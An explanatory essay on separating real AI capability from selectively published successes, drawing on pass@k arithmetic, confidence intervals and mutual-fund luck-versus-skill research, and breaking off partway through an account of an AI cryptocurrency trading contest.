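# Telling capability from lucky selection in publicized AI demonstrations

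## What a single chosen success can and cannot show

Developers and users of AI systems publish samples of the systems' output, such as poems, film clips, working programs and mathematical proofs. They usually pick each sample from a larger number of outputs, and seldom say how many there were. The public then judges the system by outputs that were picked because they were good. Investors face the same problem when a fund advertises its best years, and statisticians were studying it long before language models existed.

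Suppose a user asks a language model to write a program that draws up a timetable for a school with forty teachers, thirty rooms and a page of rules about who can teach what and when. The program runs, and its timetable breaks none of the rules. The user posts the request and the program, the post spreads, and many readers conclude that the model can now make school timetables. The user doesn't mention whether any other attempts failed.

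An attempt is one run of the model on this task, from the prompt to the finished program. The denominator is the total number of attempts behind the post, or the total number of tasks if the user also tried hospital rotas and bus schedules but posted only the timetable. Selection means choosing which attempts to show after seeing how they turned out. An attempt's budget is the money, computation or time allowed for it. The same task is an easier test for a model with six hours to work than for one with ten seconds. Capability is the rate at which a system succeeds on a stated kind of task, under stated conditions and with a stated budget.

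By that definition, no single output is a capability. A single success calls for the same caution that *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies to a single failure. The paper treats one failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be an unstable run, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

Readers of the post may conclude that the timetable is valid. Anyone can check that against the rules, and it stays true even if the user threw away a thousand failures. Readers may also conclude that the model usually produces valid timetables, but this may be wrong if the user discarded failures and posted only a success.

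### How hidden attempts weaken the evidence

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability $1-p$, and if attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

a quantity that researchers who test models on programming problems call pass@k, with k for the number of attempts. Independence is a fair assumption when a user reruns the same prompt and the model's built-in randomness does the rest. It fails when the user rewrites the prompt after each failure, since later attempts then tend to be better than earlier ones.

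If a weak model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a user who makes 100 attempts has a $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of getting at least one success to post. If a much stronger model succeeds in 30% of attempts, a user who makes only three has a $1-0.7^3$, or 66%, chance. The two posts would look the same and are about equally likely to appear.

The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move a reader between two hypotheses. It is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it multiplies the reader's prior odds. If the user made a single attempt and it worked, the ratio for a 30% success rate against a 1% success rate is 0.30/0.01, or 30 to 1. A reader who started at even odds should now be about 97% sure that the model is the stronger one. If the user made 100 attempts and would have posted any success, the stronger model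 was almost certain to succeed at least once and the weaker model had a 63% chance of doing so. The ratio is then only about 1.6 to 1, and the same reader should be about 61% sure.

| Attempts made | Chance of a success to post, p = 1% | Chance of a success to post, p = 30% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| 3 | 3% | 66% | 22 |
| 10 | 10% | 97% | 10 |
| 30 | 26% | over 99.9% | 3.8 |
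| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |

In practice, the reader does not know which row applies. If they think it equally likely that the user tried once or 100 times, they have to average the two rows, which gives 65% against 32%, a ratio of about 2. Even a 50% chance of hidden attempts therefore removes most of the evidence that the success would provide if it were known to be the only attempt.

A full count of successes could reverse the evidence for capability that a chosen success provides, not just weaken it. When a developer reports making 100 attempts and shows one that worked, readers can't tell how many others worked too. If the developer adds that exactly one worked, the result favours a model with a 1% success rate over one with a 30% success rate by more than 20 trillion to 1.

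The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* shows how selective reporting can reverse what a true report implies. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. A truthful reporter flips it ten times and says that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is biased towards heads, so if the reporter had chosen those three flips in advance, the report would favour the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. But if the reporter always mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the same report favours the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a salesman with a box that may hold a diamond. The salesman can say only true things but need not say all he knows. If he points out a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds, the buyer must also consider the signs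 he didn't mention.

### Guessing, rare success and a task that suits the system

People who call an AI success lucky may mean any of several things, and the differences matter because different checks expose them.

Guessing is success by a system that has no relevant ability. On multiple-choice tests its size is easy to estimate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) supposes that a model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest, with chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is then $a = K + (1-K)c$, and the share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is $(1-K)c/a$. With four options and 70% accuracy, the model knows 60% of the answers, and one correct answer in seven is a guess. At 40% accuracy half of them are. (The formula has no room for a model that can rule out two options and then has to toss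 a coin, which is probably common.)

The more tries a guesser gets, the more likely at least one guess is correct. For that reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its comparison of repeated samples. Open-ended questions with few possible answers can have the same weakness. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave a model probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved every problem at least once within 8,192 tries per problem. Random guessing among those 30 values would have a 97% chance of producing the correct answer to any given problem at least once in only 100 tries.

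In rare success, by contrast, the system has the ability but succeeds in only a small share of attempts. Long tasks naturally produce this pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a five-step problem in which a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model gets the whole chain right with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. At 70% per step, the probability is about 17%. The weaker model's occasional success is not a guess, although it looks like one from outside.

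Telling a guess from a rare but soundly reasoned success requires reading the model's work. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for school mathematics problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, the model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. On a harder competition the count was 5 out of 6, with one ambiguous case set aside. The samples are small, and the check required only one correct chain per problem, so some of the other right answers may still have been accidents. Still, the result is good evidence that a low success rate need not mean guesswork. Wang and colleagues use "lucky guesses" for successes on problems that a model solves less than one time in eight, which does not distinguish guesses from rare successes reached by sound reasoning.

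A system may also succeed because the chosen task happens to suit it. The timetable may resemble a textbook problem whose solution appeared many times in the model's training data, so that the model succeeds on this school every time and fails on the next one. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), this is a local ability, one that its owner can exercise only in a narrow range of circumstances, like a tennis player who can serve only when there is no wind. Rerunning the prompt will expose a rare success within an afternoon, but if the task suits the system, each rerun will make the system look more capable. Exposing a well-suited task requires testing the system on other tasks of the same kind.

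An average score can also hide whether a particular success would repeat. Dragoi and colleagues compare two imaginary models that both score 50%. One has an even chance of solving every problem on each attempt, so after solving a problem once, it would still fail half the time on that problem or any other. The other always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, so it would repeat any success, but solving one problem is little evidence that it can solve another.

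Selecting tasks is also harder to detect than selecting attempts, because every published result may be repeatable. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) describes how AI companies emphasised the tests on which their models did well. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o gave results on six of the ten standard tests that its competitor Anthropic had reported for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, but readers of the announcement had no way to find out.

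### When one success proves that an ability exists

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether doing something shows an ability to do it, which is the inference from "the model did it" to "the model can do it." Anthony Kenny's counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. Alfred Mele allows a thin sense in which a person who rolls a six was able to roll a six, and reserves a stronger sense for acts under the person's control. Romy Jaster's account is closer to the definition of capability used here, since on it an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to. *Abilities and Success* traces the conflicting intuitions about the inference to when the claim is made. Before the attempt, "I can surf that wave" means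 that surfing it is within my control, and a fluke does not show control.

One genuine success proves that a system's success rate $p$ is above zero, as it would for the darts player. Readers usually want to know whether the system was doing something better than guessing, and a single success can be close to conclusive evidence that it was.

Let $g$ be the probability that a guesser succeeds in one attempt. The probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is then at most $n \times g$. If guessing works once in $10^{12}$ attempts, a guesser who makes a million attempts has at most a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding even once. Selection from a million attempts therefore cannot plausibly explain the success, even if every failure was hidden. On a four-option question, by contrast, two or three attempts are enough to explain a success.

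The timetable program belongs with the first case. So do most programs that pass a good set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the code gives the right output for given inputs. Yue and colleagues call passing all of them by guesswork nearly impossible. They add that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random draws from a model's vocabulary would produce correct reasoning. The argument depends on $n$ being much smaller than $1/g$.

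What a chosen success shows also depends on how the output was checked. A verifier is a test that distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones without being given the answer in advance, such as a program that checks a timetable against the rules. If the verifier wrongly passes one bad timetable in a thousand, a million bad attempts would produce about a thousand apparent successes, and a success chosen from these would reflect the verifier's error rather than the model's ability. The success must also be the system's own work, which it is not if the solution was in the training data or the user corrected the output without saying so.

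When those conditions hold, the success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions and budget of that attempt, but it shows almost nothing about how often the model would succeed. A model that produces a valid timetable once in a million attempts succeeds a million times as often as the guesser. Whether it is useful to a school depends on how much each attempt costs to run and check.

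In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only if they fit it and would probably have fit it less well had it been false. By this standard, a single success chosen from many attempts gives little support to the claim that the model succeeds at least 30% of the time. If the true rate were 1% and the user made 100 attempts, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one success. The same success gives much stronger support to the claim that the model does better than a one-in-$10^{12}$ guesser, since a guesser would almost certainly fail every one of a million attempts.

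Mayo distrusts likelihood ratios as measures of evidence, partly because they can stay the same whether or not someone searched for the result. That objection doesn't apply to the ratios in the table above, because they are based on the observation that there was a success to post, and the probability of that depends on the number of attempts. Her objection that a ratio compares only two hypotheses does apply. In an example she discusses, a white swan refutes "all swans are black" but hardly supports "90% of swans are white". Likewise, one success in one attempt favours a success rate of 30% over 1% by 30 to 1, but it also favours 100% over 30% by more than 3 to 1. It refutes a rate of zero but is poor support for any particular rate above zero.

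Searching through many candidates does not always weaken the evidence. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, Mayo describes police searching a whole DNA database for the one profile that matches a criminal's. The match comes from a huge number of candidates, but the search strengthens the conclusion because the crime was real and the matching procedure is reliable. Searching a million outputs for one that passes a sound verifier is much the same.

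### Selection by the person who posts and by the audience that shares

*Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, a forum post about an early OpenAI language model, describes how easily people select outputs without intending to deceive. Users could undo a reply and ask for another, trim the text where it went wrong, and stop when they liked the result. They then posted only the interesting transcripts. One commenter thought this selection could make a model that gives one good sample in a hundred appear to give only good ones.

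Readers also select transcripts by linking to, upvoting and resharing the ones that interest them, and this would happen even if every poster were scrupulous. Suppose a thousand users each make one attempt with the 1% model and post the result, good or bad, accurately labeled as a first try. About ten succeed, and readers share those ten and ignore the other 990. The chance of at least one success is over 99.99%, and it is practically the same for the 30% model, so a stranger who sees one success learns almost nothing about which model produced it.

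The user who ran the prompt made only one attempt, so for that user the success favors the 30% model by 30 to 1. The same program is much weaker evidence for a stranger who sees the post, even though nobody said anything false. A stranger who could count the posts would recover most of the evidence, since the 30% model would have produced about 300 successes.

Anyone making the existence argument has to count everyone's attempts for the same reason. If users around the world had made a billion attempts at tasks like the timetable, the chance that guessing would succeed at least once would still be only about one in a thousand. On a task where a guess succeeds one time in a million, a billion attempts would produce about a thousand successes.

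People also share failures selectively. The person who replied about picking samples thought critics shared bad outputs even more eagerly than enthusiasts shared good ones. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly produce at least one embarrassing failure in 100 attempts, and a critic can post that one.

### Estimating a success rate from a few trials

A reader who doubts the post can choose a number of runs in advance, repeat the prompt that many times, and count every result. Ten runs take little effort, but they give only a rough estimate of how often the prompt succeeds.

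The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share of successes in $n$ runs. If all ten runs succeed or all ten fail, the term under the root is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100% or 0%, even though ten runs can't establish the rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates and found that these intervals are too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

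They recommend the Wilson interval, which is an adjusted formula included in standard software, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian version initially assumes that all rates are equally plausible, and after $s$ successes and $f$ failures it describes the rate by a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$. For ten successes in ten runs, the lower end is about 72% with both methods. Three successes in ten give a Wilson interval from 11% to 60%. A single success in a single attempt, with no selection, gives a Bayesian interval from 16% to 99%. The lower figure depends a good deal on the starting assumption.

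When all $n$ runs fail, the upper limit on the success rate is the rate $p$ at which $n$ straight failures would have only a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives about $3/n$ for small $p$, which is easy to work out mentally. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and tended to think it never happened. They give it for $n$ above 30. At ten runs it slightly overstates the limit, giving 30% instead of the exact 26%.

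Wang and colleagues apply the rule to language models. If a model has no successes in 128 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is about 2.3%, and they treat a model below that limit as incapable of the task. This cutoff is a debatable convention. The model in their own five-step example, with a success rate of 0.24%, would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, yet a user with ten thousand attempts and a verifier could expect about 24 successes.

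These intervals also take the choice of task as given. Running the timetable prompt ten times estimates the success rate for that one school. Testing ten different schools once each comes closer to what a head teacher would want to know. Ten variants of the same school's problem provide less information than ten independent trials, because a model that solves one will probably solve the others, and an interval that ignores this will be too narrow.

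## How researchers separate luck from skill in mutual funds

A mutual fund pools many people's money, and a manager invests it, often by picking stocks the manager expects to beat the market. Unlike a reader who can check the timetable program by running the prompt again, an investor can't rerun the decade that produced a fund's record. Morningstar's *Active fund manager success rates ticked up* covers about 9,200 US funds that held some $29 trillion in June 2026. If each fund had an even chance of beating its market in any year, about nine would beat it ten years in a row by luck.

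Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, use the example of Peter Lynch, who became famous as manager of the Fidelity Magellan fund. He may have had unusual judgment or been the luckiest of a large group of managers. They point out that beating a benchmark by 10% a year for five years is less convincing evidence of skill if the fund was the best of a thousand. Finance researchers can make some progress in separating luck from skill because they usually have the returns of the other 999 funds.

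### Alpha, and how long it takes to measure

A fund that holds mostly small companies will do well when small companies do well, and an investor could have got that result without the manager. Researchers therefore remove whatever part of a fund's return came from such broad movements. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, do it by fitting this equation to each fund's monthly returns:

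$$R_{it}-R_{ft} = \alpha_i + b_i(R_{Mt}-R_{ft}) + s_i\,SMB_t + h_i\,HML_t + m_i\,MOM_t + e_{it}$$

The left side is the return of fund $i$ in month $t$, minus the return on a safe Treasury bill. The four factors on the right are the whole stock market's return minus the bill's, and the returns of small companies minus large ones, cheap stocks minus expensive ones, and recent winners minus recent losers. The coefficients $b_i$ to $m_i$ measure the fund's exposure to each factor. The alpha, $\alpha_i$, is the fund's average return beyond what those exposures explain, and $e_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder in each month.

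The remainders never average out exactly over a finite record, so an estimated alpha always contains some luck. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part over a year, then after $T$ years luck alone spreads the estimates by about $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, a point that the economist John Cochrane makes in notes on Fama and French's work. The t-statistic is the estimated alpha divided by that spread. The information ratio, or IR, is alpha divided by $\sigma$, which is the reward a fund earns per unit of its own risk. Putting the two together gives

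$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = IR \times \sqrt{T}.$$

A manager who beats the benchmark by 3% a year while taking 6% of fund-specific risk has an information ratio (IR) of 0.5. The usual threshold for a convincing result is $t = 2$, which this manager can expect to reach after 16 years. Luck moves $t$ up or down by about one, so half of such managers would still fall short after 16 years. The threshold is also valid only if researchers pick the fund before looking at its returns. A fund with a true alpha of zero exceeds $t = 2$ about 2.3% of the time, so about 70 out of 3,000 such funds will exceed it by luck.

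The meaning of "no skill" depends on whether returns are measured before or after costs. Before costs, active investors as a group can only match the market, since one investor's gain relative to the market is another's loss. Fama and French found that from 1984 to 2006, US stock funds together had an alpha close to zero before expenses and about -0.8% to -1% a year after expenses. A fund with zero alpha after expenses therefore has a manager with just enough skill to cover those expenses.

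### Simulating a world without skill

Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how good the best records would look if every fund's true alpha were zero. The method simulates many artificial histories by resampling real data.

1. Estimate every fund's alpha and t-statistic from its actual monthly returns.
2. Subtract the estimated alpha from each month's return. The fund keeps its ups and downs, but its true alpha is now zero.
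3. Draw months at random from the adjusted record, allowing repeats, to make an artificial history.
4. Estimate each fund's alpha and t-statistic again from the artificial history. Some now come out high, and only luck can be the reason.
5. Rank the funds, record the t-statistic at each rank, and repeat thousands of times.

The researcher then compares the real ranking with the simulated ones, rank by rank. If the real fund at the 95th percentile has a higher t-statistic than the 95th-percentile fund in nearly every simulation, luck is a poor explanation for the top of the real ranking.

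Kosowski and colleagues found that about half of their funds had alphas that didn't follow a bell curve. Some managers bet heavily on a few stocks, and a minority of funds take much more risk than the rest. Both bootstrap studies rely mainly on t-statistics because short-lived or very risky funds produce extreme alphas by chance.

Kosowski and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2006) studied 1,788 US stock funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. They resampled each fund separately and kept the market factors in their historical order. They calculated that luck alone would have given nine funds an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 funds had one. They concluded that a sizable minority of managers, mainly in growth-oriented funds, pick stocks well enough to more than cover their costs, and that the evidence was weaker after 1990.

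The comparison suggests that about 20 of the 29 had some skill, but it doesn't show which ones. At a lower bar of 7% a year, Kosowski and colleagues estimated that half of the funds that cleared it were skilled, so an investor choosing one of them would be as likely to get a lucky manager as a good one.

Fama and French studied 3,156 funds over January 1984 to September 2006 and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In each of their 10,000 simulations, they drew 273 months at random with replacement and applied the same draw to every fund and to the market factors. If the draw included October 1987 twice, every fund that existed then went through the crash twice.

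After expenses, about 30% of the real funds had positive estimated alphas. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, and Fama and French expected investors to hail such managers as highly skilled. The t-statistic at that rank was 1.01 for the real funds, but it averaged 1.30 in simulations where every manager just covered costs, and about 92% of the simulations beat the real figure. The real funds roughly matched the simulated ones only at the 97th percentile and above, and they fell slightly short even there when the benchmark included the factor for recent winners and losers.

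The two studies differ partly because funds tend to hold similar stocks. When those stocks do well in a month for reasons that the four factors miss, many funds do well too. Joint resampling preserves this correlation, so some simulated histories contain many lucky funds at once. Separate resampling removes it, which makes such histories look rarer than they should be and makes the real winners look too good to be luck. Kosowski and colleagues reported that their results survived a check for this correlation. Fama and French objected that the check never resampled fund and factor returns together.

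Fama and French also reran the analysis on the 1975 to 2002 period. Kosowski and colleagues had found that the real 95th percentile was higher than in more than 99% of simulations. That figure fell to 82% with joint resampling, and to 68% with Fama and French's rules for which funds to include. Part of the disagreement comes from the dates studied, since the same method found less evidence of skill in the later period.

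Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, ran both bootstraps on the same set of British funds, so the period and sample were the same for both. Neither method showed the average manager beating the benchmark after fees. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat the luck distribution under separate resampling, and all failed under joint resampling.

Before expenses, Fama and French found evidence of both good and bad skill. The actual 95th percentile was 2.04, compared with 1.68 in the simulations, and the worst funds did worse than luck alone would explain. To estimate how much skill would produce this pattern, they repeated the simulations with true alphas added, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted the full sample, with a plausible range from 0.75% to 1.75%. At 1.25%, roughly one fund in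 six would have a true alpha above 1.25% a year before expenses.

An investor would struggle to find those funds. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, so a fund with a true alpha of 1.25% would have an expected t-statistic of about 0.4 after nine years, the average length of a record. Because the expected t-statistic grows with the square root of time, it would take well over two centuries to reach 2.

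### How often the tests miss real skill

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested the bootstrap methods used to separate luck from skill. They took real fund returns, set every alpha to zero, and gave a random 5% of the funds a true alpha with an information ratio of 0.75. They resampled the months to make an artificial five-year history, deleted observations until short records were as common as in the real data, and ran each bootstrap on the result. They knew the right answer each time because they had assigned the alphas themselves.

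The separate-resampling method found skill too often when the researchers had planted none. Its false alarm rate should have been 5% but ranged from 8.5% to 23.2%, depending on which rank the test compared. Fama and French's method tended to miss skill that was there. When 5% of the funds had planted skill and the permitted false alarm rate was 10%, it detected the skill at most 15% of the time.

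Harvey and Liu trace much of the second problem to funds with short histories. Fama and French included funds with as few as eight months of returns, and their simulations drew months from the whole period, including months when a given fund did not exist. A fund with 23 real months of returns could end up with between 11 and about 42 in a simulation. Very short records often produce enormous t-statistics by chance, and the longer records don't offset them. The simulations therefore exaggerate the results luck can produce, so real skill doesn't stand out.

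Requiring 60 months of returns raised the best detection rate only to 22%. Even when a tenth of the funds had an information ratio of 1, the rate was 66%. Harvey and Liu attributed the remaining difficulty mostly to the data. In one version of the experiment, the best skilled fund had an average t-statistic of 2.94 and the best unskilled fund 2.65, and on average the highest alpha belonged to an unskilled fund. When they applied their corrected tests to real funds, they found more evidence of skill than one of the two earlier studies and less than the other. Because such tests often miss skilled funds, failing to find skill is poor evidence that there is none.

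### Estimating how many funds are skilled

Both bootstraps test whether any skilled funds exist. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many there are. Their method starts from each fund's p-value, the probability that a fund with zero true alpha would show a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of funds with a large true alpha, positive or negative, cluster near 0.

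Suppose 300 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.6. Hardly any funds with large true alphas should have p-values that high, so nearly all of these 300 are zero-alpha funds. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 40% of them should be above 0.6, which implies 300/0.4, or 750, zero-alpha funds in total. At a 10% significance level, 5% of those 750, or about 38 funds, will look significantly good by luck. If 50 funds look significantly good, about 12 of them are skilled. The same subtraction among the significantly bad funds gives the number of unskilled ones.

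Barras, Scaillet and Wermers applied this to 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006, after expenses. They estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% were unskilled and 0.6% were skilled, a share too small to distinguish from zero. They estimated the skilled share at 14.4% as of early 1990.

The large zero-alpha group may include funds whose true alpha isn't zero. If a fund has a modest true alpha and an expected t-statistic of 0.4, its p-value could fall almost anywhere, so the method mostly counts it with the zero-alpha funds. Fama and French, by contrast, concluded that true alpha after costs is negative for most funds, if not all. A slightly negative alpha and a zero alpha look nearly the same in ten years of returns, so records of ordinary length probably can't settle this part of the disagreement.

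### Closed funds, later returns and shrunken estimates

All of these methods need the losers' returns as well as the winners'. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, complained that commercial databases included only funds still operating, and researchers often ignored the resulting bias or argued that it was insignificant. The missing funds can outnumber the survivors. Of the actively managed US funds investing in large growth companies two decades ago, 66% have since closed and fewer than 1% beat their passive benchmark, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*. Counting only the surviving third would make the success rate about three times as high.

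Researchers' own rules for selecting funds can also reintroduce the bias. Blake and colleagues use the term look-ahead bias for studies that include only funds that lasted some minimum time, because nobody could have known at the start which funds would last. Kosowski and colleagues used a five-year minimum, which Fama and French blame for the difference between the 82% and 68% figures above. Harvey and Liu's simplest fix has the same drawback, so they also devised a version that keeps funds with as little as a year of returns and discards implausible simulated t-statistics.

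A persistence test is statistically simpler. The researcher ranks funds on one period and checks how the top ones do in the next, when the luck that helped them should be gone. Of the US stock funds in the top quarter in 2021, 0.46% stayed there every year through 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026). If each year's ranking were random, the expected figure would be $0.25^4$, or 0.39%.

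A skilled fund can easily fail that test. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 among peers with no skill would make the top quarter in about 43% of years, but would do so four years running only about 3% of the time. Results from shorter tests also vary widely. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 29% of the top-quarter large-company funds of 2023 stayed in the top quarter for the next two years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. A year earlier, the same measure was 0%. The increase is more likely to have come from one kind of stock staying in favour, which kept the same funds on top, than from a sudden change in skill.

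Fama and French see a more general weakness in persistence tests. They argue that a ranking based on a short period is mostly noise, so skilled funds may not be in the top group. In a 2009 draft of their paper, they reported that persistence was temporary and largely disappeared after 1992. Kosowski and colleagues did find persistence in the top tenth of funds.

An investor who has to put a number on one fund can shrink its estimated alpha toward the average. The share to keep is the variance of true alphas divided by the total variance of the estimates. With Fama and French's figures for returns before expenses, that is

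$$\frac{1.25^2}{1.25^2+3.4^2} \approx 0.12.$$

If a fund has an estimated alpha of 10% a year, the best guess for its true alpha is then about 1.2%. This assumes every fund has the average standard error; a fund with a longer record would keep more of its estimated alpha. Similarly, Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, describes a study in which the economist Bradford Cornell attributed about 92% of the variation in one year's performance among 1,034 similar funds to random noise.

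Shrinkage requires each fund's whole record, but if the assumed spread of true alphas is right, the investor needs no further correction for having picked the best fund out of thousands, because the formula already discounts the highest estimates as mostly luck.

### Funds that start in private

In a practice called incubation, fund companies sometimes start several funds with their own money, run them out of public view for a few years, and open the ones that did well. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, but that the advantage disappeared once they opened to the public. Incubated funds also attracted more money than other funds when they opened.

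Companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds from 1996 to 2005, the period Evans studied, according to the Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*. One company incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its public performance was mediocre. Luck alone can easily produce such a return. If twelve funds have no skill and each has fund-specific risk of 15% a year, their three-year average returns will have a standard deviation of $15/\sqrt{3}$, or about 8.7%, and the best of the twelve will beat its benchmark by about 14% a year on average.

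Selection may not explain the whole advantage. *Star Creation*, a law review article on the practice, notes that some companies gave their private funds subsidies that ended once the public could buy the funds. Companies also don't open only the winners. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the released funds had underperformed in private, and that companies tended to open these when they were of a type that attracts large inflows.

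Evans could study the hidden funds because companies that wanted to advertise a private record had to file it with the US securities regulator. He found that leaving out each fund's early returns, or its returns from before it had a public ticker symbol, removes the bias from a database, but leaving out small funds does not. Fama and French, who had relied on a size limit, checked it against ticker dates for 1999 to 2006 and found that the choice made almost no difference to their results.

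### What carries over to AI

Most parts of a fund study have a counterpart for a published AI success, though some are hard to obtain.

| In fund research | For an AI system | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A fund | One system in a fixed form, with its prompt, tools and budget | The developer, and outsiders if the details are public |
| One month's return | The result of one attempt | The developer for all attempts, the public for the chosen ones |
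| Alpha | The success rate above that of a baseline on the same tasks | Anyone who runs both on the same tasks |
| A zero-alpha fund | A guesser, or an older system that the new one should beat | Anyone who can calculate the odds or run the older system |
| All funds, including closed and incubated ones | All attempts, tasks and versions, including those never shown | Usually only the developer |
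| Returns after the ranking date | Attempts at new tasks that the developer did not choose | Anyone with access to the system |

Incubation is the fund practice most similar to running AI attempts that the public never sees. A developer who tries a dozen versions of a system and publishes the best score is doing what the company with a dozen private funds did, and that version's next score will probably be lower for the same reason.

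A fund company can close a bad fund, but it can't delete the bad months of a fund it keeps open. An AI developer has more freedom, because it can show three good outputs from one system and discard the rest. Shrinkage alone won't correct for this selection. Suppose earlier systems succeeded on 5% of similar tasks, and a reader gives this history the weight of 20 attempts, or one success in 20. Three successes in three attempts raise the estimate to 4/23, or about 17%. If those were the only successes in 60 attempts, the estimate is 4/80, which is still 5%.

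The bootstrap fails more completely when the record contains only successes. Its second step subtracts a fund's average performance, which can't be calculated without the bad months. Resampling ten published successes produces ten successes every time, so a researcher learns nothing about luck from it. When a developer does keep complete results, the dispute between the two bootstraps is still relevant. Similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together, as funds with similar holdings do, so a researcher comparing several systems should resample whole groups of related tasks and apply the same draw to every system.

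Outsiders can often do without the developer's records, because AI attempts are easy to repeat. The formula for t works with attempts in place of years. A system that succeeds 30% of the time, against a baseline known to succeed 20% of the time, has an advantage of 0.1 per attempt and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}$, or 0.46. The ratio of the two is about 0.22, so t should reach 2 after about 84 attempts. A tester could run that many attempts at a short task in an afternoon, while a good fund manager would need 16 years to reach the same t. Long tasks with large budgets cost more, but the tester can still run more attempts instead of waiting years for new returns.

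People can also check many AI outputs directly, whereas nobody can inspect a profitable stock purchase and confirm that it was skilful. An investor should discount a chosen fund's 10% alpha to about 1%, and a reader should be just as wary of a success rate inferred from chosen outputs. But a proof that passes a sound checker needs no such discount, however many failed attempts came before it. If an AI system trades stocks, though, nobody can rerun the market it traded in or verify that a profitable trade was skilful.

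## AI systems that trade and forecast

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which it gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency without human help. Few AI demonstrations come closer to a mutual fund's record. Outsiders could check the trades on a public ledger. Nof1 also named the entrants in advance and published a result for all six, so readers know how many entrants the contest's best result came from.

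Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how six models traded perpetual futures on six coins. These contracts follow a coin's price and allow leverage, meaning positions larger than the money behind them. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its own account, and replied with an order to buy, sell short (bet on a fall), hold or close a position. All six models had the same prompt and received no news.

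The Alpha Arena trading contest lasted 17 days, from 18 October to 4 November, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of its first two seasons. Qwen3-Max won with 43 trades, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 and lost more than half its money, partly to fees. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder posted.

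| Model | Return (Sina) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
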